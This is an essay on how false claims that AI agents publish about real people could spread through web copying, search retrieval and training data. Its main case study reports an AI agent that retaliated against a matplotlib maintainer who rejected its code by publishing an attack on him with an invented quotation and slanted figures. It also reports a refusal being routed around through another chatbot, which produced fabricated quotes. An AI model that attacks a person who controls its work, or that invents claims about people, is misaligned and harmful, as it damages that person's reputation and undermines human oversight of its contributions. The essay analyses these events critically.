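# Can false claims that AI agents publish about real people end up in later AI models?

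## How a claim on a web page can reach a later model

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Developers train it on a very large collection of writing, most of it from the public web. Companies have used these models to build agents, which are AI systems that act over many steps with little human review of each one. Agents can use tools, including some that publish text online, and they now write about named people. Some of what they write is false, and some is slanted, meaning that it selects or frames true material to give a misleading judgement.

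Later models train on web text and also search the web, so text that an agent publishes this year can shape another model's answers next year. Whether it does depends on a series of separate events, and evidence that one of them occurred is easily mistaken for evidence that they all did. If a model learned a false claim in training, it can repeat the claim without consulting a web page, and the error is harder to detect and much harder to correct than when a chatbot quotes a false page.

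### What laundering means

A claim is laundered when it gains apparent support from more sources while losing its provenance, the record of who or what produced it, when, and from which sources. A commentary in Lawfare uses the word this way for Kremlin narratives that fill fringe websites until AI systems summarising the web repeat them. Laundering can happen without anyone intending it, since a site that copies a claim may believe it.

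The apparent source of a claim affects whether models accept it. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested six configurations of AI systems that search for material and write reports, giving them misleading material presented as different kinds of source. On average, the systems adopted the false conclusion 61.0% of the time when the material looked like a research paper and 37.5% of the time when it looked like a social media post. The gap between high-authority and low-authority sources was smaller, about 15 points. So a claim that moves from a post into something resembling a paper becomes more persuasive, even with no new evidence.

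Laundering differs from hallucination, in which a model invents a claim that no page carried beforehand, though the invention can start a chain if somebody publishes it. It also differs from open quotation, in which a model attributes an accusation to, say, a named blog. The model may still spread something untrue, but the reader can see the blog and judge it. A person lying directly to a reader is a third case, and there the reader at least knows who is making the claim. Hallucination is the hardest of the three to tell apart from laundering in practice, because an invented answer and a laundered one can read exactly alike.

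### The six steps

1. Publication: an agent puts the claim on a web page that others can reach.
2. Copying: other sites scrape, quote or reword it. This includes citogenesis, in which a publication copies an unsourced claim and others then cite that publication as evidence for it.
3. Retrieval: a live model fetches one of the pages while answering a question.
4. Inclusion: the text enters a training corpus, the filtered collection from which a language model first learns.
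5. Learning: training alters the model's weights, the numbers inside it, so that it can state the claim without looking anything up.
6. Republication: a person or an agent publishes the model's output, which becomes a new page for others to copy.

A claim can skip some of the numbered steps. A chatbot can retrieve a page within days of publication, and an agent can post the chatbot's answer, without any training. A training corpus can also include a page that no chatbot ever retrieved.

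In an invented example, Odile Trask tunes pianos in a small town, and three web pages mention her: a business listing, a concert programme and a school newsletter that thanks her. An AI agent that reviews local businesses then falsely posts that a school dismissed her in 2019 for keeping parents' deposits. To prove step 1, an investigator would need a dated archive copy of the post and evidence tying it to the agent, such as account logs or an admission by the agent's operator, because the writing style would not be enough.

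A trade directory rewords the post, and two review sites reword the directory's version. Agreement among these sites is weak evidence of copying (step 2), since they might all be reporting a real event. Stronger evidence would be a shared oddity, such as the same misspelling of a school's name, together with publication dates that fit the order of copying and no independent source for the claim.

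### From a page to a live answer

Retrieval starts from a search index, a stored catalogue of pages visited by an automated program called a crawler. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system finds web documents that match the user's question, appends them to the prompt and has the model answer from them. The documents are then in the context window, the text that the model can take into account as it writes, but the model's weights do not change.

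Google tells website owners that its AI answers draw on its ordinary Search index, and that these answers can use a page only if it is indexed and eligible to appear in Search with a snippet. Its model also generates several related searches from one question. If a parent asks whether Trask is a good piano tuner, the model might therefore search for complaints about her, which could bring up a post that the parent's own words would have missed.

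The best evidence for step 3 is a log of the pages the system fetched. A link in the answer is weaker evidence. Sadeddine and colleagues point out that a model may cite a page that only cites the original, or make up an answer and attribute it to a real source.

### From a page to a training corpus

Many training corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) break the route into stages. Someone must be able to place the text on a page, the crawler and text-extraction software must capture it, and the filters must let it through. Extraction removes code, menus and other clutter, leaving plain text. Reader comments usually survive because they are in the page's basic HTML, but the content of automated adverts does not, because it loads only after the page has opened.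 Filtering then removes most of the remaining text.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the developers of a family of models with a fully public training process filtered web text. They started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl snapshots. They first filtered out documents for spam addresses, unusual lengths, stray symbols, repetition and languages other than English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. A classifier then scored the remaining documents for quality, and the developers could repeat the best-scoring text up to seven times while dropping the worst. None of these steps checks whether a statement is true.

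In Trask's case, removing duplicates would reduce thirty word-for-word copies of the agent's post to one document, but thirty thorough rewordings could all remain. When pages were nearly identical, Ettinger and colleagues kept the one with the latest crawl date. If the directory had copied the post almost verbatim, the corpus could therefore keep the directory's version instead of the agent's, which would obscure where the claim came from.

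Finding Trask's accusation in Common Crawl would show only that a developer could have used it. Proving step 4 requires searching the developer's training corpus. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) present a tool that takes an answer from an earlier Olmo model and searches that model's 3.2 billion training documents for the same wording, usually within seconds. It finds only verbatim matches, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as the cause of the answer. Outsiders cannot run such a search for models whose developers keep the corpus secret.

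### From the corpus to the weights

In pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, the model predicts the next word of a text, and the training software adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the correct word more likely. This repeats across trillions of words. In the next phase, instruction tuning, the developer trains the model on sample requests paired with good responses, so that it answers questions instead of just continuing text.

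After both phases, a model can still be unable to answer a question about a sentence it can recite. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed this in *Physics of Language Models* with biographies of 100,000 invented people, each containing six facts such as birthplace and employer. They trained small models on all the biographies, tuned them on questions about half the people and tested them on the other half. The models answered 9.7% of the test questions correctly when trained on one biography per person, and 96.6% when trained on five with different wording and shuffled sentences. In the models trained on varied wordings, Allen-Zhu and Li could identify a person's employer from the model's internal states at the name alone, whereas after a single wording they could do so only once the model had processed the sentences preceding the employer.

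*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) adapts the same kind of data and again treats varied wording as essential to learning a fact rather than memorizing text. Allen-Zhu and Li's percentages should not be applied to the open web, because their models saw little except biographies, and saw them hundreds of times. But the direction of the effect is bad for Trask, because sites that reword an accusation to make it look like their own supply the variety that helps a model recall a fact from a person's name.

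*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) came closer to real conditions. It mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text, with between 1 and 256 copies of each, and trained models with up to 8 billion weights. Models retained less from the same number of copies when the corpus was larger. They no longer retained the biographies at the end of training if the copies appeared only in the first quarter, but retained more than usual if the copies appeared in the last quarter. After 16 copies, an 8-billion-weight model could supply a missing detail almost perfectly when prompted with most of a person's biography. It did much worse when prompted with only the name, which is how a stranger would ask about Trask, although training on paraphrases helped when there were many copies.

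Instruction tuning can further weaken a claim's effect on a model. Graf and colleagues planted preferences for one company over another in pretraining text, and the resulting bias was clear before tuning but much weaker afterwards, especially in their larger models.

To prove step 5, an investigator needs the model to produce the accusation when given Trask's name but no web page, and needs to compare the result with another test. Ideally, the comparison would be with a model trained on the same data except the false text. Wei and colleagues could build such a model, but an outsider studying a commercial chatbot cannot. An easier substitute is to ask the same questions about tradespeople who do not exist. If the model also makes up scandals about them, its answer about Trask may be an invention that matches the published claim by coincidence.

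The last step needs its own evidence. Suppose a local news site asks a model for background on the town's small businesses and prints the accusation from its response. Only a record of the prompt and response would show that the accusation came from the model and wasn't copied from a web page. The article can then appear in search results and in later training data. Researchers use the term "model collapse" for the loss of variety and accuracy when successive generations of models are trained on model output.

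### Telling retrieval and weights apart

A claim that a model retrieves from the web can disappear when the page is removed, provided no copies remain, but a claim learned in training stays until the developer retrains or replaces the model. Sadeddine and colleagues note that a model may therefore keep giving out personal information after the person has withdrawn it from the web.

The two routes already have separate controls. OpenAI uses one crawler for search, OAI-SearchBot, and another for training, GPTBot. A third program, ChatGPT-User, visits pages in response to users' requests. A site can block the training crawler and still appear in search answers. If it allows both crawlers, OpenAI may use one crawl for both purposes. Changes to a site's search permissions take about a day to register, but no such setting changes a model that has already trained on the page.

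The simplest way to tell which route a claim took is to switch search off and ask again in a fresh conversation, so that no earlier answer is left in the context window. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that switching search off raised error rates on recent news questions by 31 to 46 percentage points, which means many of the correct answers had depended on fetched pages. The models still picked the right answer from five options 51% to 61% of the time, when blind guessing would score 20%. Some of those correct answers came from stored knowledge and some from inference or luck, so asking a model whether a school dismissed Trask, yes or no, would prove almost nothing. An open question about her career is a far better test, because a model is unlikely to come up with missing deposits by chance.

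Dates can also rule out a model's weights as the source of a claim, though they cannot prove that the weights were the source. A claim that first appeared after the model's training cut-off, the date after which its corpus contains no text, cannot have come from that corpus. This check requires care because a model may have several cut-offs. The web text for Olmo 3 ran to the end of 2024, but its copy of Wikipedia dated from March 2023.

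The cleanest test uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on a computer with no internet connection, so it cannot retrieve the claim from the web. With a fully open model such as Olmo 3, an investigator can also search the training data for the claim. The result applies only to the model tested and is weak evidence about a commercial chatbot trained on other data.

### Why private people are more exposed

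*Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) gives that name to search terms for which the relevant material is limited, non-existent or deeply problematic. Anyone who publishes on such a term faces little competition in search results. A false story about Trask competes with only three other pages, none of which mentions her leaving a job, while one about a head of state competes with thousands.

An audit called *LLMs grooming or data voids?* applied the idea to chatbots. In April 2025 the researchers asked four chatbots with web search 13 questions based on Kremlin disinformation. They asked from two countries and repeated each question several times. Of the 416 answers, 21 supported the false claim. The chatbots cited the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked sites, in 34 answers, almost all to narrow questions that mainstream outlets had not covered. The researchers concluded that gaps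 in coverage explained the pattern better than deliberate seeding of training data did. That seems right for these cases, but the sample was small and they did not test the competing explanations separately. The claims were also political, so applying the finding to a private person such as a piano tuner takes some inference.

A model's stored knowledge has gaps in the same places. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) found that a model's ability to answer a factual question depends on how many relevant documents were in its training data. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a 2026 review by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, describes the loss and distortion of rarely mentioned facts as a continuing problem. These gaps matter when a model retrieves a page, because text in the prompt influences larger models more when its subject is unfamiliar from training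 than when it is familiar, according to *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024). A model that learned nothing about Trask in training has no stored knowledge to compare with the page it retrieves.

Obscurity also gives her some protection. If models learn rarely mentioned facts poorly, the same should be true of falsehoods, and a single post may leave no usable trace in the weights. Retrieval is therefore the more immediate danger for a private person, and learning from training data becomes a serious risk mainly after other sites have repeated and reworded the claim. But the web's varied writing about celebrities may weaken this protection. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave varied biographies to only some of their invented people, the models also became better at answering questions about the rest, who had one biography each.

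*Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) found that changing facts inside four models made related, correct facts turn wrong more often when they were about popular subjects than when they were about obscure ones. The experiment did not test how easily a model learns a new false claim about a subject it knows almost nothing about, such as Trask.

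## The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer, and the invented quotations that followed

In February 2026, something similar to the imaginary Odile Trask's experience happened to a software engineer named Scott Shambaugh. An account that identified itself as an AI agent published an attack on his character, and two days later a respected news site attributed quotations to him that ChatGPT had made up. The early part of the route is unusually well documented because most of this happened on public websites and Shambaugh wrote four long posts about it.

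### A closed contribution

Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Maintainers decide which proposed changes to accept. Matplotlib had been getting many poor proposals written with AI, and its maintainers had begun to require that a human show they understood the code. Shambaugh (2026) writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the problem got worse after the release of OpenClaw, free software for running agents on a personal computer, and Moltbook, a social network where those agents post.

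On 10 February an account named MJ Rathbun proposed replacing a few lines of matplotlib with faster ones. Shambaugh closed the proposal and explained that the task was for human contributors. The agent then published "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story" on its own website, accusing him of being prejudiced and insecure and of wanting to protect "his little fiefdom".

A second post, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), described how the agent carried out the attack, partly under the heading "Counterattack". The agent searched for Shambaugh's past contributions on GitHub, where matplotlib's developers store and discuss their code. It then wrote the attack, put it online and linked to it from the page where he had closed the proposal. The post's list of the agent's actions ends with "Made it a permanent public record".

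The agent soon apologized and admitted that its response had "crossed a line", the local news site Hoodline (2026) reported. It kept proposing code changes to other projects and blogging about them. Six days after the attack, the agent's operator came forward anonymously, and the account then became inactive.

### Facts, inventions and slant

Some of what the agent wrote was true. Shambaugh had closed the proposal because it came from an AI agent, and he had done so without discussing the quality of the code. He had also made his own speed improvements to matplotlib, at least seven by the agent's count.

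The agent's clearest invention was a thought it attributed to Shambaugh. It wrote that its code had led him to wonder "what's my value?", and put the question in quotation marks as if he had said it. It presented the passage as its own guess, so a careful reader could discount it, but a few lines later it stated the guess as fact: "It's insecurity, plain and simple."

The agent also took credit for a result that Shambaugh had measured, and accused him of feeling threatened by it. *Two Hours of War* lists a 36% speed-up, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds, as the result of the agent's work. Shambaugh had found the improvement and run the benchmarks. Both timings come from the task description he wrote, as the agent acknowledged in its original proposal, which survives in Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*.

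The agent's charge of hypocrisy was slanted. It complained that matplotlib had accepted a 25% speed-up from Shambaugh and refused a 36% one from an AI. But the task description gave a speed-up of 36% for one kind of input and 24% for another, and the lower figure is about the same as Shambaugh's. The agent also left out why the task existed. Shambaugh had reserved it for beginners, and says writing it up took him longer than making the change would have. The maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile and machine-dependent to be worth having, though the agent could not have known that when it wrote the posts.

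A correction works best against the inventions, which can be checked against a record, and badly against the hypocrisy charge, where both percentages are real but the choice of them is at fault. In February Shambaugh called the post defamatory. In March he told Jim Weiss, in an interview for *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, that it was not libellous and that its untrue parts did no material damage to his reputation. He said some of the damaging parts were technically true but would be shameful only if he had turned away a person.

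### Whether a human was behind it

The operator described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether an AI could contribute to scientific software. In a statement that Shambaugh reproduced at length, they said they had told the agent to find bugs, fix them and blog often about the work, and that most of their messages to it were five or ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on one of its proposals, they usually told it to reply without asking them. They said they had neither ordered the attack nor read it before it was published, and had responded to the complaints only by telling the agent to "act more professional". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that they apologized to Shambaugh "if" the experiment had harmed him.

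The operator also released the agent's personality file, a page of plain English that OpenClaw agents read at the start of each session. It describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and includes instructions to have strong opinions, not to "stand down", and not to be "an asshole". The agent could edit this file, and the operator says they do not know when two of the more combative lines appeared in it. Shambaugh was struck by how tame the file is. It contains none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. If the file is genuine, its tameness is the most worrying detail in the case, because many people could write something similar without meaning harm.

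It may not be genuine. The agent's blog had the same text without the last few lines, but the operator could post there too, so the match is only weak evidence that the text is genuine.

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. His best evidence is the account's GitHub activity, which continued at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. The attack appeared about eight hours in. The agent's posts also read like typical AI prose, while the operator's statement is rambling and has spelling mistakes.

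All this is strong evidence that a person didn't type everything by hand. It is much weaker evidence against a directed attack, because an operator could have sent one instruction in the eighth hour and left the agent to do the rest.

Others were more doubtful that the agent had acted on its own. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* said there was no way to know whether the account was an autonomous agent or a person posing as one, and noted that Moltbook had been full of people posing as bots. Pixel Envy's *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes* said a mixture of generated text and human intervention was likely, and called it irresponsible to take the story at face value. Techdirt wrote that the operator had probably prompted the agent.

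404 Media and Pixel Envy wrote before the operator came forward, and they were right to hold back given what was public. The operator's statement added only their own account, and they had a reason to play down their part. The operator then deleted the virtual machine the agent ran on, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted* (2026), and any logs on it were presumably lost. Shambaugh's odds look reasonable, but nobody can test them now.

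The answer matters a good deal for deciding who is responsible. An operator who ordered the attack is responsible for it. One who gave an agent a combative personality and then ignored it was careless, and the makers of OpenClaw and of the models may share some of the blame. Either way, someone has to find the operator first. Shambaugh told Weiss that this would probably take a subpoena to GitHub for an email address and another to the email company, and that even then the search might lead nowhere.

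Whether a human approved the page matters far less for where the claim goes next, because crawlers and chatbots handle the page the same way in either case. But if agents attack people without instructions, the number of such pages no longer depends on how many humans hold a grudge.

### The quotations in Ars Technica

On Friday 13 February, the technology news site Ars Technica published a story by Benj Edwards, its senior AI reporter, and Kyle Orland, its senior gaming editor, about the attack. It quoted from Shambaugh's blog. Ars had not contacted him, and when he read the story he found quotations attributed to him that he had never written. In one of them, he supposedly warned that inaccurate content could become "part of a persistent public record".

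Shambaugh's blog blocks AI scrapers, and he guessed that ChatGPT had failed to open the page and produced plausible quotations instead. Edwards gave a different explanation. He said he was in bed with a fever, adding material from Shambaugh's blog to a draft from the day before, when he tried to extract verbatim passages with an experimental tool built on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The tool refused because the blog post described harassment. According to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*, Edwards then pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, mistook a paraphrase for Shambaugh's own words, and did not check it against the blog.

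If that is right, ChatGPT had the true text in its context window and the exchange still produced false quotations, so blocking scrapers would not have helped. The phrase about a public record may have come from the agent. Shambaugh's post quotes the agent's maxim that "Public records matter", and a loose paraphrase could easily have misattributed the idea to Shambaugh.

404 Media reported that Ars pulled the story later that Friday, leaving an error page in its place. On Sunday the editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, published a note admitting to "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool" and apologising to Shambaugh. A reader of Shambaugh's blog had copied a message that an Ars staff member posted on Friday, indicating that the story was already down, although TheWrap dates the removal to Sunday. Edwards took full responsibility and said that Orland had played no part in the error. By 28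 February his author page described him in the past tense, and Harrison Dupré confirmed in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* that Ars had dismissed him.

The invented quotations were far milder than the agent's attack, and Shambaugh might have agreed with them, but they appeared much more credible. Rathbun's website was labelled as the work of an AI agent. The Ars story had two human bylines, appeared on a site that forbids unlabelled AI text, and put the invented words in quotation marks with a named blog as their source. People rely on these signs when deciding not to check a claim, and the results of *Is Deep Research Reliable?* suggest that AI systems rely on similar ones. A commenter on Shambaugh's blog added that Wikipedia accepts Ars as a source. A filter against AI-written pages would probably not have caught the story, since by Edwards's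 account humans wrote everything in it except the quotations.

Ars carried out the last of the six steps, republication. But ChatGPT's output came from text that Edwards had pasted in, not from words the model had found on the web or learned in training, so the case shows step 6 happening without any of the earlier steps.

The paraphrase could have done real damage if it had turned a denial into an admission. Shambaugh was following the coverage closely and had a blog that thousands of people were reading that week. Otherwise, Ars might have corrected the paraphrase more slowly, or never.

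When Ars announced in its correction that the story had fallen short of its standards, some readers took this to mean that the attack itself was in doubt. Shambaugh asked Ars to restore the story's full text and state exactly what was wrong with it.

Fisher said that the error appeared to be isolated, and he may be right about Ars, but other publications have made similar errors. Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, keeps a running list of such failures for Press Gazette, a trade publication. Many entries involve other kinds of failure, such as columns by authors who do not exist. In one nearly identical case, the New York Times presented an AI summary of the views of Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's opposition, as a quotation from him. CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026) is by someone who, like Shambaugh, was given invented quotations, in this case by a European journalist who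 later apologised for using AI. A list like Tobitt's includes only cases that came to light, so it cannot show how often this happens, and it probably over-represents famous and well-connected people, since they are the most likely to notice.

### How far the claims have travelled

The agent's accusations were widely copied within days (step 2), but with very little laundering, since nearly every copy identified their origin. Shambaugh quoted long passages of the attack to answer it, and 404 Media quoted some of the same lines in its report. Both said where the words came from. No news outlet seems to have reported in its own voice that Shambaugh is prejudiced.

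Ordinary readers were easier to persuade. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked directly to the agent's blog instead of to his own account or the GitHub discussion. This was his impression, but two later versions made the number sound firmer, though neither was hostile to him. The Decoder reported it as roughly a quarter of the people who commented on the controversy, and a comment under Shambaugh's post, signed by another OpenClaw agent, referred to "the 25% persuasion rate".

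The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, also preserves the invented quotation, in a copy of the post where Shambaugh exposed it. The quotation there includes the words "Shambaugh wrote", and the note that Ars was misquoting him comes on the next line. A program that cuts pages into short passages might separate the quotation from the note, although nobody has shown that this has happened.

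Pixel Envy wrote that the agent deleted its attack after the backlash, but this seems to be a mistake. Hoodline found the apology and related posts still on the agent's site, and Shambaugh takes the fact that the attack stayed up after the apology as a sign that no human was supervising the agent. Slashdot's *Ars Technica's AI Reporter Apologizes For Mistakenly Publishing Fake AI-Generated Quotes* (2026) reports that in mid-February the agent was still blogging about a demand that it delete its criticism of Shambaugh or lose access to a service called OpenRouter. Shambaugh asked GitHub to leave the agent's account up as a public record. In December 2026 a web search still returned *Two Hours of War* at its original address, so at least one search index holds it, and a chatbot that uses such an index could fetch it.

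Shambaugh had worried about this in his first post. He thought a person who came across the attack would probably be puzzled and look into it. But he wondered what would happen if the HR department at his next employer asked ChatGPT to review his application. It might find the attack, sympathise with a fellow AI and report that he was a prejudiced hypocrite. The sympathy is speculative, but a model without it would give the same answer if it accepted an unfamiliar page's claims without checking them.

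There is little evidence of what chatbots have said about Shambaugh. In mid-February he asked several of them to research the affair, and reported that safety filters often ended the conversation at once. Two of his commenters offered another explanation, at least for Anthropic's Claude. They said people had been posting, all over the agent's GitHub pages, a string of characters that makes the model refuse. If they were right, Claude had been reading those pages, which would be a sign of retrieval. Step 3 is possible here but unproved, because Shambaugh published no transcripts and there seems to be no record of any chatbot repeating the accusations as fact, or of anyone testing for it systematically since.

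A hiring assistant that searched for Shambaugh's name today would probably describe him as the engineer an AI attacked. That is largely because he recognised straight away that the author was an agent, spent hours that week writing a reply, and drew so much coverage that his name is now the opposite of a data void. When Matias (2026) asked on social media in November whether anyone was collecting examples of agents used for harassment, the post linked to Shambaugh's account, not the agent's. Odile Trask would have had only three old web pages to counter an agent's claims. Shambaugh made a similar point when he wrote that the next thousand people would not be ready.

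Nobody has shown that the attack or the retracted article entered a training corpus, or that any model learned from them. Olmo 3's web text ends more than a year too early to include them. Commercial models with later cut-offs may well have trained on some of these pages, but outsiders cannot check. If one of those models knows the story without searching, it most likely learned the version in which an AI agent smeared a volunteer, because dozens of writers told that version in their own words.

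## False claims about people that encyclopedias and newspapers confirmed for each other

Nearly everyone who repeated the attack on Shambaugh mentioned that an AI agent had written it, so readers could discount it. Other false claims about real people have passed between Wikipedia and the press with no such warning, and one lasted six years. The best-documented cases are older than chatbots. Investigators could find the edit where a claim began because Wikipedia keeps past versions of its articles.

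The word "citogenesis" comes from a 2011 strip of the webcomic xkcd, in which a writer copies a claim from Wikipedia and a Wikipedia editor then cites the writer's article as a source for it. Newspapers copied invented claims about Joe Streater, Maurice Jarre and Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg from Wikipedia, but Guttenberg's seems to be the only case in which an editor then cited a newspaper to restore the claim.

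### Joe Streater and the point-shaving scandal

In the 1978–79 season, gamblers working with the mobster Henry Hill paid Boston College basketball players to keep scores within margins that suited the gamblers' bets. Streater had played eleven games for the college the season before and then left. Hill described the scheme in Sports Illustrated in 1981 and named three players, but he did not name Streater.

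Wikipedia's article on the scandal was created in May 2007. On 12 August 2008, someone on the Massachusetts network of Goodwill, a charity, added Streater's name to the article five times, mostly by writing "and Joe Streater" after another player's name. Ben Koo, who runs the sports blog Awful Announcing, could find no one who had connected Streater with the scandal before that day.

The article had cited court documents, newspaper coverage and a book by David Porter, a reporter for the Associated Press (AP). *College player falsely linked to sports scandal by Wikipedia; the Nobel Prizes* (Gamaliel, 2014) reports that someone at the same Goodwill address deleted all the references in December 2008. They may have been deleted earlier, because a notice at the top of the article about its lack of sources is dated September 2008. The notice was still there in 2014.

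By then, many sports outlets had repeated the claim. A 2012 AP story named Streater among the players the gamblers had persuaded to fix nine games, and ESPN, Yahoo and the Seattle Times ran it. Sports Illustrated named him too, despite having published Hill's own account. Dozens of newspapers and broadcasters carried a slideshow that included him, and a presentation warning student athletes about gambling included him as well.

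Koo argues that the claim began on Wikipedia because it appears nowhere before the edit, the detailed accounts of the scandal omit Streater, and the college's roster shows he had left. This is strong evidence of the claim's origin, but weaker evidence of where any one publication got it. Koo has no admission from AP or Sports Illustrated that their writers used Wikipedia, and a later writer could have taken the name from AP.

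Message board users occasionally pointed out that Streater was not on the team that year, but others dismissed the objection because so many articles said he was involved. These copies had the same effect on readers as a footnote would have had, but Koo does not show anyone citing them in Wikipedia itself, so this is not citogenesis in the strict sense.

Koo discovered the error by chance. In October 2014 he reviewed an ESPN documentary about the scandal and remarked that it left out one of the four players he had read about. A former Boston College player emailed to ask whom he meant, then told him that Streater had already left. Koo doubted this at first because there were so many references. He then checked the rosters and asked Porter, who said he was "mystified as well". The day before Koo published, an anonymous editor removed four of the five mentions from Wikipedia, and another editor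 soon removed the last.

Koo never found Streater or learned whether he was alive. Of the people in these cases, Streater is the most like the imaginary Odile Trask. The only surviving coverage of him was a few clippings about a promising freshman, and nobody had ever had a reason to write that he did not take bribes.

### A quotation for Maurice Jarre's obituaries

Jarre, a French composer who had won Oscars for his film music, died at the end of March 2009. Late that night Shane Fitzgerald, a 22-year-old sociology student in Dublin, added a made-up quotation to Jarre's Wikipedia article, in which Jarre predicted that he would die with "a final waltz playing in my head". Fitzgerald wanted to show how journalists use the internet as a primary source, and he hurried so that the quotation would be there when they started work in the morning.

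According to IrishCentral, Wikipedia's editors deleted the student's quotation at once the first time he posted it and within six minutes the second time. His third attempt stayed up for 25 hours, long enough for newspapers to copy it. The Irish Times' *Student's Wikipedia hoax quote used worldwide in newspaper obituaries* lists the Guardian, the London Independent, the website of BBC Music Magazine and papers in India and Australia among those that published it.

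Nobody noticed for weeks, until Fitzgerald emailed the newspapers himself. The Guardian published a correction, which Columbia Journalism Review's *The Wikiback Effect* (2009) reprinted. An AP report in Asharq Al-Awsat describes The Guardian as the only publication to have admitted the error publicly by then. Others had changed or deleted their obituaries without comment, and a few still carried the quotation. The silent changes did not alert people who had already copied the old text, and The Irish Times found the quotation intact on dozens of blogs, websites and newspapers.

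Fitzgerald told AP he was "100 percent convinced" that the words would have gone down in history as Jarre's if he had kept quiet. He may well be right, although there is no sign that anyone cited an obituary in Wikipedia to support the quotation. The editors had deleted it because it had no source, but within a day or so it had several, including the Guardian. Somebody could easily have restored it with a footnote to one of them, and the original objection would no longer have applied.

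Newspapers can make this kind of mistake without Wikipedia. When the actress Patricia Routledge died in 2025, the Independent and the Express published an invented text about her, and both named the blog Jay Speak as their main source. A blogger's post, *i have no facts and i must scream* (2025), describes a ten-minute check of her stage career, which found that she had worked steadily after turning 70 but not in Shakespeare. The Independent took its piece down when that blogger complained, but the Express did not. Naming the blog was better than giving no source, but a reader would still have assumed that two national papers had checked the text.

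### Guttenberg's eleventh name

Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg, a German politician from an aristocratic family, has ten given names. On the evening of 8 February 2009, the day before he officially became economics minister, someone added an eleventh, Wilhelm, to his German Wikipedia entry. The Local's *Wikipedia prankster dupes German media* reports that the mass-circulation paper Bild printed the longer name on its front page the next day and asked in the headline whether readers had to remember it. Spiegel Online, the country's leading news site, also used it. Its reporter had checked the name only in Wikipedia, although the news agency DPA had sent out the correct version.

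In a German essay published that spring, Haase points out that editors had noticed the extra name straight away and asked for a source on the article's discussion page, where many journalists did not look. An editor removed the name. Then, according to Techdirt's *Wikipedia's Circular Logic Pops Up Again* (2009), someone restored it and cited one of the press stories. The demand for a source had twice kept Fitzgerald's quotation out of Jarre's article, but here it led to a citation for the false name.

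The evidence for this last part is weaker than the number of accounts suggests. In *Political tiff, error repeated in press, predictions of doom*, Cryptic C62 and Ross (2009) say they relied on an anonymous Slashdot report, *False Fact On Wikipedia Proves Itself*, which was based on the prankster's own post on BILDblog, a site that criticises the German press. Haase's essay cites the discussion page directly and confirms the request for a source, but mentions only that editors soon corrected the mistake. The prankster's version is believable, and readers can still check it against the article's edit history.

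The BILDblog confession appeared on Tuesday, and by Thursday Bild and Spiegel Online had published corrections. Bild added that the minister had only ten names. The error was trivial, and journalists could have checked it with the minister himself. It would probably have come out within weeks even without the confession, because he was newly appointed and a rival news agency had the right answer.

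### What kept the claims going, and what ended them

Each invention was plausible in context. Streater had played for the right college and was wrong by only a year, and one more name in a list of ten hardly stands out. Fitzgerald wrote a line that an obituary writer would want to quote. An unsourced edit has to stay up only until a journalist reads it, so it helps if nobody finds it odd.

The journalists did not say where they got the claim. If AP had written "according to Wikipedia", a reader who found the claim in both places would have known there was only one source. Without the credit there appeared to be two, and the second was a respected news agency. Once somebody cites the news report, in a footnote or in an argument on a message board, the claim will still have support even if an editor deletes the original edit from Wikipedia.

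Corrections rarely reach the publications that copied a false claim. Wikipedia does not notify newspapers when an editor removes a sentence, nor do newspapers that quietly edit their websites notify the blogs that quoted them. The Irish Times found the quote Fitzgerald invented still spreading elsewhere more than a month after it was removed from Wikipedia.

Two of the three deceptions ended because the person responsible confessed, and the third because a former player happened to read a film review. The newspapers' own checks ended none of them. This is worrying for claims that an AI model makes up, because there may be nobody who knows they are false and can confess, as a hoaxer can. Nobody at Ars Technica knew that ChatGPT had invented Shambaugh's quotations until he complained. There may also be cases that nobody has discovered, because an invented detail in an encyclopedia that cites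 a newspaper looks the same as a true one.

### An encyclopedia written by a model

Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It opened on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles and had more than six million by August 2026. Grok, xAI's language model, writes the articles and can revise them without a reader's request. Readers cannot edit the articles but can suggest changes through a form, and Grok decides whether to accept them.

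For *What did Elon change?* (2025), Triedman and Mantzarlis downloaded nearly all of Grokipedia in its first days and compared it with Wikipedia. About 56% of the articles carried a notice that Grok had adapted them from Wikipedia, and these stayed close to the original. The rest were rewritten more freely and were typically 4.6 times as long as the Wikipedia version. Most biographies in a random sample were among these rewritten articles. Only the adapted articles came with a public log of Grok's changes to Wikipedia's text, so people reading their own entries usually could not tell what Grok had added.

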